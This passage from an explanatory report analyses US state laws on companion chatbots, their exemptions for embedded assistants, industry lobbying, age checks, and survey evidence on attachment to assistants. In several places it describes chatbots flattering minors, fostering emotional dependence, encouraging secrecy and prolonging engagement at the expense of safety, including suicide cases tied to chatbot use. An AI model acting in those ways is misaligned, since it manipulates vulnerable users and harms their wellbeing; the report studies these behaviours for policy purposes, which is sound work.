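Some of Google's involvement is public. Transformer found that the company had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that a Google representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill's text at a March 18 hearing. McQue reported that many state bills had "heavy input from the tech industry," under an NPR headline about Google drafting chatbot laws around the country. Google had reason to care which chatbots the bills covered. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, sued the company over his relationship with Gemini. Google responded that AI models "are not perfect"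 and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

Parents and advocates in Colorado considered the bill the work of Google lobbyists, according to *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. One of those parents was Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using Character.AI chatbots. Montoya had approached Colorado lawmakers in the hope of making chatbots safer for minors, but later asked Polis to veto the bill. She objected mainly to its standard of "technically feasible" safeguards, which she feared companies would define for themselves.

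Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill. He said Google was working with lawmakers provision by provision while being "consistent on what they want to see." His group also argued that Hawaii's rules on minors could push companies into verifying ages or collecting too much data. That objection counters the charge that the industry was happy with everything in the bills, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot should be exempt because it is part of another product. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions.

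Some version of the exemption is defensible. It makes little sense to require crisis protocols and annual reports for a button that shortens an email, so a state whose law covers every program that simulates conversation needs some way to exempt it. But a test based on where a chatbot appears also exempts a full assistant that opens in a side panel of the same email program.

It is harder to judge how much Google wrote. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, said that it incorporated parts of other states' measures, according to The Colorado Sun. The embedded-service exemption could not have come from California, though, because SB 243 has none, and Transformer identified it as an addition to Oregon's model. Sponsors may have copied the exemption from each other's bills, but the evidence of Google's support and suggested edits does not establish who wrote it first.

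If Google's lobbyists did write Colorado's first draft, they lost important parts of it in the House, which removed the original exemption, raised the penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and made each unlawful output a separate violation. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a statement issued when Polis signed the bill, presents the law as a win for the students and community groups that campaigned for it.

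Lobbying also shaped the California law that many of these bills drew on. According to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, several technology groups at first opposed both SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064, then backed SB 243 as the alternative after securing "significant concessions." The Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised New York's S9051B, which has no embedded-service exemption, as a bill produced by lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates."

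### Inkwell in four places

Suppose Inkwell's maker licenses it to other companies, which build it into an office suite, a search page, a messaging app and a smart speaker. The table uses the Colorado Senate committee's wording, on the assumption that the floor amendments did not change these exclusions.

| Where Inkwell appears | California, SB 243 | Colorado, HB 1263 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
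| Office suite for families | None, if anyone uses it for more than work | Probably embedded service | None |
| Office suite for an employer's staff | Business operations, if staff use it only for work | Business use | Internal business use |
| Search page | None | Probably embedded service | None |
| Messaging app | None | Possibly embedded service, unless the app is a social media platform | None |
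| Smart speaker | None | Voice assistant, if it meets the limits on sexual content and self-harm | None |

New York's S9051B exempts research assistance if the chatbot cannot respond on topics outside that purpose. The condition is better read as excluding any chatbot that can do something besides research. Under that reading, Inkwell would not qualify, because it can comfort a student who types that she feels worthless. The operator might argue that the search page qualifies because people research every topic, so no topic is outside the purpose, but then the condition would exclude nothing.

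Under a separate provision of Colorado's bill, a search engine is not an operator "solely because" it provides access to a conversational AI service. This protects a search page that links to Inkwell's website. But a search company that offers Inkwell as its own assistant is doing more than providing access, so it would need the embedded-service exemption.

Inkwell needs no exemption under Oregon's law or New York's Article 47 unless its maker adds the emotional check-in. The check-in could also matter in Colorado, where the embedded-service exemption does not cover a feature designed to "encourage emotionally dependent interaction." A regulator there would want to know whether the feature's designers had tracked how often students returned.

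## What must covered chatbots do, and what would that change in a general assistant?

An assistant that meets a law's definition and has no exemption must follow the same rules as a romance app. The laws of 2025 and early 2026 require fairly modest changes. California's Adam's Law and New York's S9051B, both signed in the fall of 2026, go much further. They affect how an assistant may talk to a teenager, what it may remember about her and, in California, how long she can use it each day.

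### Notices, crisis referrals and limits for minors

All twelve state companion laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to Tobey and colleagues. New York's Article 47 requires little else, and the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) has no separate rules for minors.

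ZwillGen lists three duties that California's SB 243 imposes on operators when they know a user is a minor: disclosing that the chatbot is AI, reminding the user every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct.

Washington and Oregon also limit emotional manipulation of minors, which California's SB 243 does not. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warned businesses that already complied with SB 243 about this difference. Washington bars techniques such as excessive praise, mimicking a romantic partnership and prompting a minor to come back for emotional support, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026). Oregon's prohibitions include guilt-inducing messages and manipulative rewards for staying in the conversation, according to PolicyRisk, a site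 that summarizes bills.

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 | Oregon, SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start, then every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human | At the start, then every three hours | Clear notice |
| Crisis protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with clinical best practices |
| What triggers duties toward minors | No such duties | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or aims the chatbot at minors | Operator has reason to believe the user is a minor |
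| Reminders for minors | Same as for adults | Every three hours | Every hour | Every three hours |
| Limits on sexual content for minors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on emotional manipulation of minors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting on crisis referrals | None | Yearly, to the state | Published online | Published online |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Claims under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

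The notices would cost the maker of Inkwell, the hypothetical homework assistant, almost nothing. The crisis protocol would take more work because it applies to every conversation, including one about a student's essay on the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*. Inkwell's maker would need a detection system that can tell literary analysis from distress, and would probably set it to refer too many students rather than too few. Tobey and colleagues note that in Oregon, the operator must also use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

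Washington's limit on praise is the requirement most likely to affect an ordinary tutoring session. But Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as applying to techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship or prolong one, so saying "Well done!" after a correct answer should be allowed.

### Adam's Law: assessments and audits

California's SB 1119 repeals SB 243's three duties toward known minors and replaces them with a much longer list. The final text reproduced by GovBuddy doesn't delay the repeal, so it takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties begin on July 1. This appears to leave a six-month gap in which neither the old break reminders nor most of the new protections apply.

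From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarize its test results, describe its methods and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why it ran no tests of its own. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found and keep a record of them.

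A "substantial modification" is any update that materially changes what a chatbot does or how well it does it. Companies often update the models behind general-purpose assistants, so the assessment could become a routine part of every major release. The law eases this burden by allowing one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

The first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that comes afterward, and another must follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The attorney general receives a summary of the audit, and the public gets a shorter one. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can obtain it for cause.

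The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, becomes law. The dates are the same in both, but the version tied to AB 1405 omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported in mid-September that Governor Newsom had already signed bills on independent audits.

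Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This will probably spare many small companion apps, while the companies behind the best-known assistants must pay for audits from the start.

### Adam's Law: what a teenager would notice

For every user under 18, four settings must start out restrictive:

- The chatbot does not carry information over from earlier conversations.
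- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total chatting time, across all of the operator's companion chatbots, is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account keeps the defaults until she turns 18.

The time limits apply regardless of what the child is doing. A student writing a term paper due in the morning reaches the two-hour limit at the same point as one chatting with a simulated boyfriend. The limit addresses the main worry about companion apps, but on Inkwell it may cut off a student in the middle of a paragraph, and her parents could prevent that only if they had already linked an account.

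The default limit on memory has exceptions. Inkwell could still store preferences, including "educational settings," so it could remember that a student is in tenth grade. By default, it could not remember that she is halfway through an essay on the Dust Bowl, because it learned that in an earlier conversation. A student aged 16 or 17 may reopen a saved conversation and continue it, as long as the operator doesn't use saved conversations to build a lasting profile of her. The statute doesn't give younger students this permission, which implies that for a 14-year-old even reopening yesterday's draft counts as memory. Another clause seems to allow memory by default for the older group if the operator has effective safeguards, although the general rule requires it to be off. A court or the attorney general may have to reconcile the two.

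Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of output to children. Some involve dangerous material, such as encouragement of self-harm or sexual content. Others concern how the chatbot relates to the child: claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, asking for money to keep the relationship going, and using praise that is "disproportionate to the context."

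Inkwell could comply with nearly all of these requirements. It could still comfort a student who has had a horrible day, because consoling her once does not encourage her to rely on it. It could also praise her argument if the argument is good. Its emotional check-in ("You sounded worn down on Tuesday") would be off by default, since it depends on memory.

If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It need not notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger. The operator may not sell a child's personal information or use what she says about herself to target advertising, though it can show ads related to products she mentioned in the same session.

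Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents can sue only over actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Unlike SB 243, the new law sets no fixed sum for a small injury, so lawyers have less reason to collect thousands of minor claims against a popular assistant.

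### New York's twelve features

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told IAPP that California had built a safety governance framework, while New York relies on twelve categories of prohibited behavior (LaCasse). New York's S9051B requires no risk assessments, audits or time limits. The table lists its "unsafe AI companion features" in the order they appear in the text published by the New York State Senate. The examples are invented, and some are arguable.

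| The chatbot may not | What this could rule out in an assistant |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions | "I'm so happy you passed!", or answering history questions in the voice of Abraham Lincoln |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or an authority role | "As your tutor, I want you to redo this" |
| Present output as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals | "I prefer your first title" |
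| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "What a brilliant question!" |
| Ask about or comment on the user's emotions beyond a direct response | "How are you feeling about school?" |
| Use health, well-being or personal matters from over twelve hours ago or an earlier session | "Is your knee still hurting?" |
| Deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | "I was thinking about you last night" |
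| Have other features that the attorney general bans by regulation because they simulate companionship or deceive minors | Unknown until the attorney general acts |
| Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for hiding a skipped meal |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | "Let's keep this between us" |
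| Optimize engagement at the expense of its own safety guardrails | Continuing a dangerous conversation because the user would otherwise leave |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Retelling an explicit scene from a novel |

Anyone who runs an assistant responsibly could meet several of these requirements with little difficulty. The second may have an odd effect, because a product sold as an AI tutor may imply a professional relationship just by using the word "tutor."

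California's list requires reasonable measures, so an operator with good safeguards has a defense if the model still produces a bad sentence. New York's list has no such standard and prohibits a feature that generates a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. An operator can argue that one stray sentence isn't a "design feature," the statute's term. That argument seems strong for a rare accident, but weak for repeated outputs that the company's own tests would have revealed. Few companies will want to rely on it, because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation and there is no rule on whether violations are counted by sentence, conversation or child.

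### Three ordinary exchanges

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo pastes the first page of her Dust Bowl essay into Inkwell and asks how to improve it. Inkwell answers, "Great start! I love the image of dust coming under the door. I think your second paragraph needs a source."

"I love" suggests a human emotion, and both "I love" and "I think" present the feedback as personal opinion. "Great start!" is flattery if the start is mediocre. If the start is great, the praise isn't flattery in the ordinary sense, but the statute doesn't define the word. Inkwell could instead write, "The image of dust coming under the door makes the opening concrete. The second paragraph needs a source." The student would get the same advice with less warmth. Some students may need that warmth to keep writing, but the law would leave this exchange largely unchanged.

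Next she asks Inkwell which of two thesis statements it likes better. The ban covers "prompted or unprompted" opinions, so her asking makes no difference. But it applies only to output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so it allows a judgment with reasons. Inkwell can tell her that the second thesis is more specific and therefore easier to support. If she asks whether the government did enough for Dust Bowl farmers, it can set out the arguments on each side.

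An operator could comply more easily by deleting "I think" from the assistant's answers, but that might make students more inclined to defer to the machine. A student who reads "I think the second one is better" can see that this is one fallible view, while "The second one is better" sounds like a fact, even though the same model produced it in the same way.

The third exchange changes most. On Monday evening the student tells Inkwell that she is terrified of Friday's chemistry exam. On Tuesday afternoon she asks for a practice quiz, and Inkwell replies, "Here you go. Are you still feeling nervous about Friday?" The question is about her emotions, goes beyond her request, and uses information about her well-being from an earlier session. The law would bar using that information even if she had closed the app and reopened it ten minutes later, because the ban applies once a new session starts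 or more than twelve hours pass.

Inkwell can still make the quiz. If she writes on Tuesday that she is scared, it can respond, but only as if she had never mentioned the fear before. It is less clear whether Inkwell may remember the exam date, because the statute does not define a matter "personal to the user." A cautious operator would probably have Inkwell forget the date too.

More seriously, if the student had written on Monday about hurting herself, the same rule would stop Inkwell from using that to read an ambiguous message more carefully on Tuesday. The rule makes no exception for safety, although California's definition of memory exempts information "necessary to ensure the child's safety." New York's attorney general might be able to soften the rule through regulation. Unless that happens, the law makes it harder for a chatbot to notice that a child's condition is getting worse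 over several days.

Governor Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reported. The provision restricts only the use of that information in conversation and does not require an operator to delete the transcript.

### What New York changed, and what it kept

The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, raised many of these problems in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), its May 9 memo opposing the bill. The council was criticizing an earlier version of the bill, and legislators met some of its objections.

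The original bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), barred a chatbot from calling itself "I," "my" or "me." The council pointed out that a shopping assistant could not have written "I found three options for you." The original also let injured people sue for punitive damages, and presumed that a chatbot that had encouraged a user's self-harm had contributed to it. The first amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), contains none of these provisions. The final text also no longer names model developers as responsible parties. The council had objected that developers cannot control what an operator does with their models.

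Other amendments made the bill stricter. The original prohibited flattery only where a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, so it would have allowed nearly all classroom praise. The amended text prohibits flattery altogether. It also makes explicit that the ban on personal opinions includes those a user asks for, and it limits the customer service exemption to chatbots that cannot discuss anything else. One ban became narrower for no obvious reason. The enacted list no longer covers output promoting substantial physical harm to other people, which the first two versions covered.

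The legislature did not address several of the council's complaints. The twelve-hour rule and the attorney general's power to add features remain. An operator gets no chance to correct a violation before a lawsuit, and clearly disclosing that the chatbot is AI is not a defense. There is still no exemption for education.

The council said that the rule on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", but that is not a question about emotions. It was right that an AI tutor could not tell a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer" without legal risk.

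The technology industry still opposed the bill after the amendments. In July, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Hochul to veto it. In *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), CCIA called the definitions vague and subjective and argued that the law should protect only children under 13, which would have excluded all teenagers. LaCasse reported that when Hochul signed the bill in October, she shared a letter from the mother of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after prolonged chatbot use.

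The enacted law bans features, so an operator can lawfully give a 15-year-old an assistant without them. The council's prediction of an effective ban on minors may still prove partly true, because an operator that can't reliably suppress "I think" and "Great question!" might exclude young users in New York to avoid the risk. Adam's Law creates a similar incentive, because an operator that keeps children off its chatbot altogether avoids the assessments, parental controls and audits. It needs only to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Smaller companies that earn little from teenagers would be the most likely to exclude them.

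### How an operator finds out who is a minor

Rules for minors work only if the operator can tell which users are minors. Age assurance is any method of estimating or checking a user's age, and the state laws differ in how much they require.

SB 243 does not require age checks. Its special duties for minors apply once the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives a company little reason to ask. Oregon's threshold is lower. According to PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision*, the operator must act when it has "reason to believe" a user is underage. Users often give a general-purpose assistant such reasons, for example by mentioning a homeroom teacher or a learner's permit. Under SB 243's standard, it is harder to say when a company "knows" something that a user has typed to its model but no employee has read.

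Adam's Law replaces this approach with a choice. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain how the first option works:

1. The operating system on a phone or computer collects the user's age when someone sets up an account.
2. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request an age signal from the operating system or app store. The signal puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
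3. Once the developer has the signal, the law treats it as actually knowing the user's age range.
4. If the signal can't settle the matter, typically because the person is using a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor under the standard in California's 2024 social media law.

California's attorney general proposed regulations in May that would define that standard, and the final version is due by the end of 2026. The draft would allow facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It would not allow a box where users just state their age.

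The signal is convenient because someone enters an age once, during setup, and every app can use it. But the signal is wrong if that age is wrong, and it describes the account rather than the person holding the device, so a 12-year-old using her father's tablet will appear to be an adult. The browser route matters more for assistants than for many companion apps because people often open an assistant in a browser tab while they work.

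In New York, an operator may provide a listed feature only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The approved methods come from Article 45 of the state's General Business Law, which the Business Council describes as New York's age verification framework, and from any further rules that the attorney general issues. Until such rules take effect, S9051B sets its own conditions. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The method must reasonably guard against evasion. A user's own word is enough to establish that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the operator to keep it.

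The bill requires age checks for everyone, yet it defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The Business Council saw a contradiction, but the two provisions can work together. An operator that skips the check breaks the law if it provides an unsafe feature to anyone. If an operator uses an approved method and mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, it has probably complied, because it does not actually know she is a minor. That could change if she later mentions her age in a chat.

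Colorado's law requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia's law imposes a similar duty, but Tobey and colleagues note that it applies only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on August 11 and took comments until October 26. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy Colorado and California, so a company could build one system for both states.

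When Cynthia Montoya asked for a veto, she raised the fear that companies would decide for themselves which safeguards were "technically feasible." Colorado's draft also addresses that fear by listing what the attorney general would consider, including how effective the available safeguards are and whether the company tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records.

### What adults would face

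Age estimation can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. Neither Adam's Law nor S9051B limits how often a method may make either mistake. An operator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. For example, it could treat anyone who looks younger than 25 as a minor until that person shows identification. Fewer 16-year-olds would pass as adults, but many more college students would have to show identification to use an ordinary assistant.

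Even a small error rate affects many people when a product is popular. Suppose an assistant has 10 million adult users and one million users under 18, and its age check misclassifies about 3 percent of each group. It would treat about 300,000 adults as children and 30,000 children as adults. Most mistakes would involve people close to 18, whose age is hardest to judge by appearance. Many of the wrongly restricted adults would therefore be students, who have some of the best reasons to use Inkwell.

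The consequences for an adult who fails or refuses the age check vary by state. In California, an adult who uses the app on a phone set up with the right age may notice nothing, while one who uses a browser may have to submit to a face scan or show identification. If the operator instead chooses to apply the child protections to everyone, every adult starts with memory off and a two-hour daily limit, and the operator may lift those defaults only once it actually knows that the user is not a child. Few companies that sell assistants to professionals could accept those defaults, so in practice most would have to check ages.

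In New York, an adult who declines the age check can still use the version of the assistant that the law allows for minors. That version can draft her letters and debug her code, but it is not allowed to offer an opinion when she asks for one or remember the next day that she mentioned her mother's surgery. The operator could avoid age checks by giving all New Yorkers this version, which might be the cheapest way to comply for a product meant only for homework. A company whose adult customers pay for an assistant that remembers personal details will want to check their ages.

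## Do people form attachments to general-purpose assistants?

Some people do form attachments to general-purpose assistants. Some members of one Reddit forum wear wedding rings for partners that run on ChatGPT, and others grieve when OpenAI replaces a model. The number of people who feel this way is much harder to estimate, because researchers have counted different things. A student who asks an assistant how to talk to her roommate wants advice. If she comes back for comfort after an argument, she wants emotional support. She is attached to the assistant only if she would miss it or has begun to prefer it to her friends. Most published figures measure advice or support, but people often cite them as evidence about attachment.

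### What people write to assistants

The personal share of ChatGPT use depends a good deal on how messages are categorized. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper on consumer accounts by Chatterji and colleagues, sorts messages by topic and by what the user was trying to do. Only 1.9 percent had relationships and personal reflection as their topic, and 0.4 percent were games or role-play, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11 percent in the purpose category "Expressing," which mostly means personal reflection, exploration and play.

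The 1.9 percent is a share of messages, so it is a poor guide to the share of people. Someone who sends a hundred messages a week about spreadsheets and two about her loneliness would barely affect it. Yet the United Nations University article treats the figure as proof that ChatGPT is not becoming a therapist or companion.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and found that 2.9 percent were "affective", meaning personal exchanges that people start out of an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were requests for coaching or advice about other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1 percent, which Anthropic attributes to training that discourages it. The study excluded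 story writing and very short role-plays, so an affectionate scene that a user framed as fiction would not count. Claude is open only to adults, so the study contains no evidence about teenagers.

Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counseling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else. It did not track individual users, so it could not tell whether the same people kept coming back.

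Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found personal guidance in about 6 percent of the remaining 639,000. That is about double the earlier study's figure, but the two percentages measure different things and do not show a trend. The newer study defines guidance as asking what to do in one's own life, including about money, health and careers. Relationships were the main topic in only 12 percent of those conversations, or about 0.7 percent of the total.

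The evidence of a trend is better for OpenAI. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that, in a sample of 100,000 conversations, the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Personal tasks made up the difference, but these include tasks such as planning a holiday, which need not involve attachment.

All of these studies use a language model to sort the conversations, because there are too many for people to read and privacy rules limit who may read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes two common errors. A model that must give an answer for every conversation will make one up when there is little evidence, and the descriptions it writes tend to overstate harm. Such errors could inflate a count of troubled users. A classifier can also miss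 attachment, because a user who chats to an assistant all evening while asking for recipes may look like someone interested in cooking.

Outsiders have had little chance to check companies' reports on how people use their AI. In Guo's article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said of these reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic has since let three outside groups design their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only totals and categories. Early results from the Oxford group link warmth in Claude's replies to more positive feeling among users, though this may be because cheerful people draw warmer replies rather than because warm replies cheer people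 up.

### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI has published one estimate that comes closer to measuring attachment. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users who show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" at around 0.15 percent. The company looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by the middle of that year, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the working paper. The calculation is short:

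700,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,050,000

In a single week, about a million people, or roughly 0.15 percent of users, showed signs of attachment. Only 0.03 percent of messages showed such signs, so counting messages makes attachment look rarer than counting people does.

The million is a rough figure. OpenAI warns that because such cases are rare, its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful number of them. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, those mistakes would account for about 700,000 of the million. It will also have missed some people. The figure covers only one week, so the number of people who show these signs at some point in a year could be considerably higher.

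OpenAI's standard is also fairly strict. A user who is very fond of ChatGPT but has a job and often sees friends might not meet it. Whether or not such users need protection, legislators can't use the 0.15 percent figure to determine how many people have a "relationship" with an assistant.

### What people tell survey researchers

Surveys count people and can include those who use several products. They find much more emotional use than the message counts suggest, partly because they usually ask whether someone has *ever* used a chatbot this way.

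The two best-known surveys of teenagers are Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) and Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents, according to Courthouse News. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) covers adults, and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks the results down by age.

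| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, teenagers | Ages 13 to 17, September–October 2025 | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| Pew, teenagers | Same | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, April–May 2025 | Any use of an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Common Sense Media | Same | Use at least a few times a month | 52% |
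| Pew, adults | US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support from a chatbot | About 10% |
| Pew, adults | Those under 30 in the same survey | Emotional support from a chatbot | About 20% |

The gap between 72 percent and 12 percent comes largely from the questions. Common Sense Media told teenagers that AI companions were "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want," according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The survey named Character.AI and Replika as examples but also counted ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used it as a companion. Common Sense Media told them to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, so teenagers had to decide for themselves whether joking with ChatGPT after finishing an essay counted. Playing a scene with a character from a favorite show also counted, though a teenager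 can do that without forming a bond.

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that about one in three teenagers had used an AI companion for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes role-play and practicing conversation. About the same share found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. That is closer to attachment than anything in Pew's table, but the survey grouped assistants with companion apps, so its results don't show which of the two teenagers found satisfying.

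Common Sense Media has since surveyed younger children too. Its census of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, conducted in March 2026, found that 86 percent used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day (Common Sense Media, 2026). The organization says that some of these children confide in AI. The polling firm reached the children through their parents (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), so those who confide in a chatbot may have been reluctant to say so.

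In another national survey, about 25 percent of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites that result to argue that the behavior is mainstream. Both this figure and Pew's one in ten can be right, since Pew's is a share of all adults, including those who never use a chatbot.

### Assistants and companion apps compared

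General-purpose assistants have far more users than companion apps. ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika had over 30 million registered users by August 2024 and that Character.AI had reached 20 million users by March 2024. Replika's count may include people who opened the app once and deleted it.

The gap is smaller when measured by how much people use these products. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a rate of 20,000 requests per second for Character.AI, or about 1.7 billion a day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. The two companies may count differently, and the figures are from different dates, but a service with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users was handling a comparable amount of conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*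 (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also cites research showing that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

The risk to any one user could therefore be much higher on a companion app, even if assistants account for as many attached people overall. If one million of Character.AI's 20 million users were attached to a character, the rate would be 5 percent, more than thirty times OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. The 5 percent is only an illustration, because none of these studies includes a comparable estimate for companion apps.

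Scientific American reported that in Pew's 2025 data, 59 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23 percent used Gemini and 20 percent used Meta AI. Common Sense Media's 72 percent figure is not a comparable measure of companion app use, because it could include teenagers who had only ever used ChatGPT.

### How an attachment starts

Many companion chatbot laws assume that a person who wants a companion seeks one out. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this against what people on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI say about themselves. They collected 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts, from December 2024 to August 2025, and had a language model classify them. The forum had more than 27,000 members and welcomed users of any product. ChatGPT or another OpenAI system was the companion in 36.7 percent of posts, Claude in 3.5 percent, Character.AI in 2.6 percent and Replika in 1.6 percent.

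These figures show that people can become seriously attached to a general-purpose assistant, and that such cases are numerous enough to dominate a large forum. They do not show that over twenty times as many people have romantic relationships with ChatGPT as with Replika, because Replika's users have their own forum and at least 46 percent of the posts named no product.

The same study is the usual source for the claim that people form these relationships by accident. In 10.2 percent of posts, the writer had not been looking for a companion, compared with 6.5 percent in which the writer had been looking for one. The accidental relationships most commonly began with work or another practical task. One member who had not set out to find romance described growing close to a chatbot over several months of poetry, creative projects and problem-solving.

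Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally," which is too strong. Only 16.7 percent of the posts, about 250, included anything about how the relationship started, and in roughly two-fifths of those the writer had gone looking for one. Members also have a reason to play down having looked, because a love that grew out of shared work sounds more respectable than one that came from searching for a chatbot girlfriend. The researchers note how often newcomers stress that they weren't lonely or looking.

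The posts about loss are stronger evidence of attachment. About 17 percent of the discussion concerned model updates, especially OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and members described their companions as gone or changed beyond recognition. They still had the same app and account, but they missed a particular manner of speaking that OpenAI had changed.

About a quarter of the forum posts described a clear benefit to the writer's life, 3 percent described clear harm, and 9.5 percent acknowledged emotional dependence or addiction. The sample probably favors good experiences, because a supportive forum attracts satisfied people and anyone who gave up on a companion has little reason to stay. The classifications are also uncertain. When the researchers ran a second language model over the posts, its classifications agreed only moderately with the first model's.

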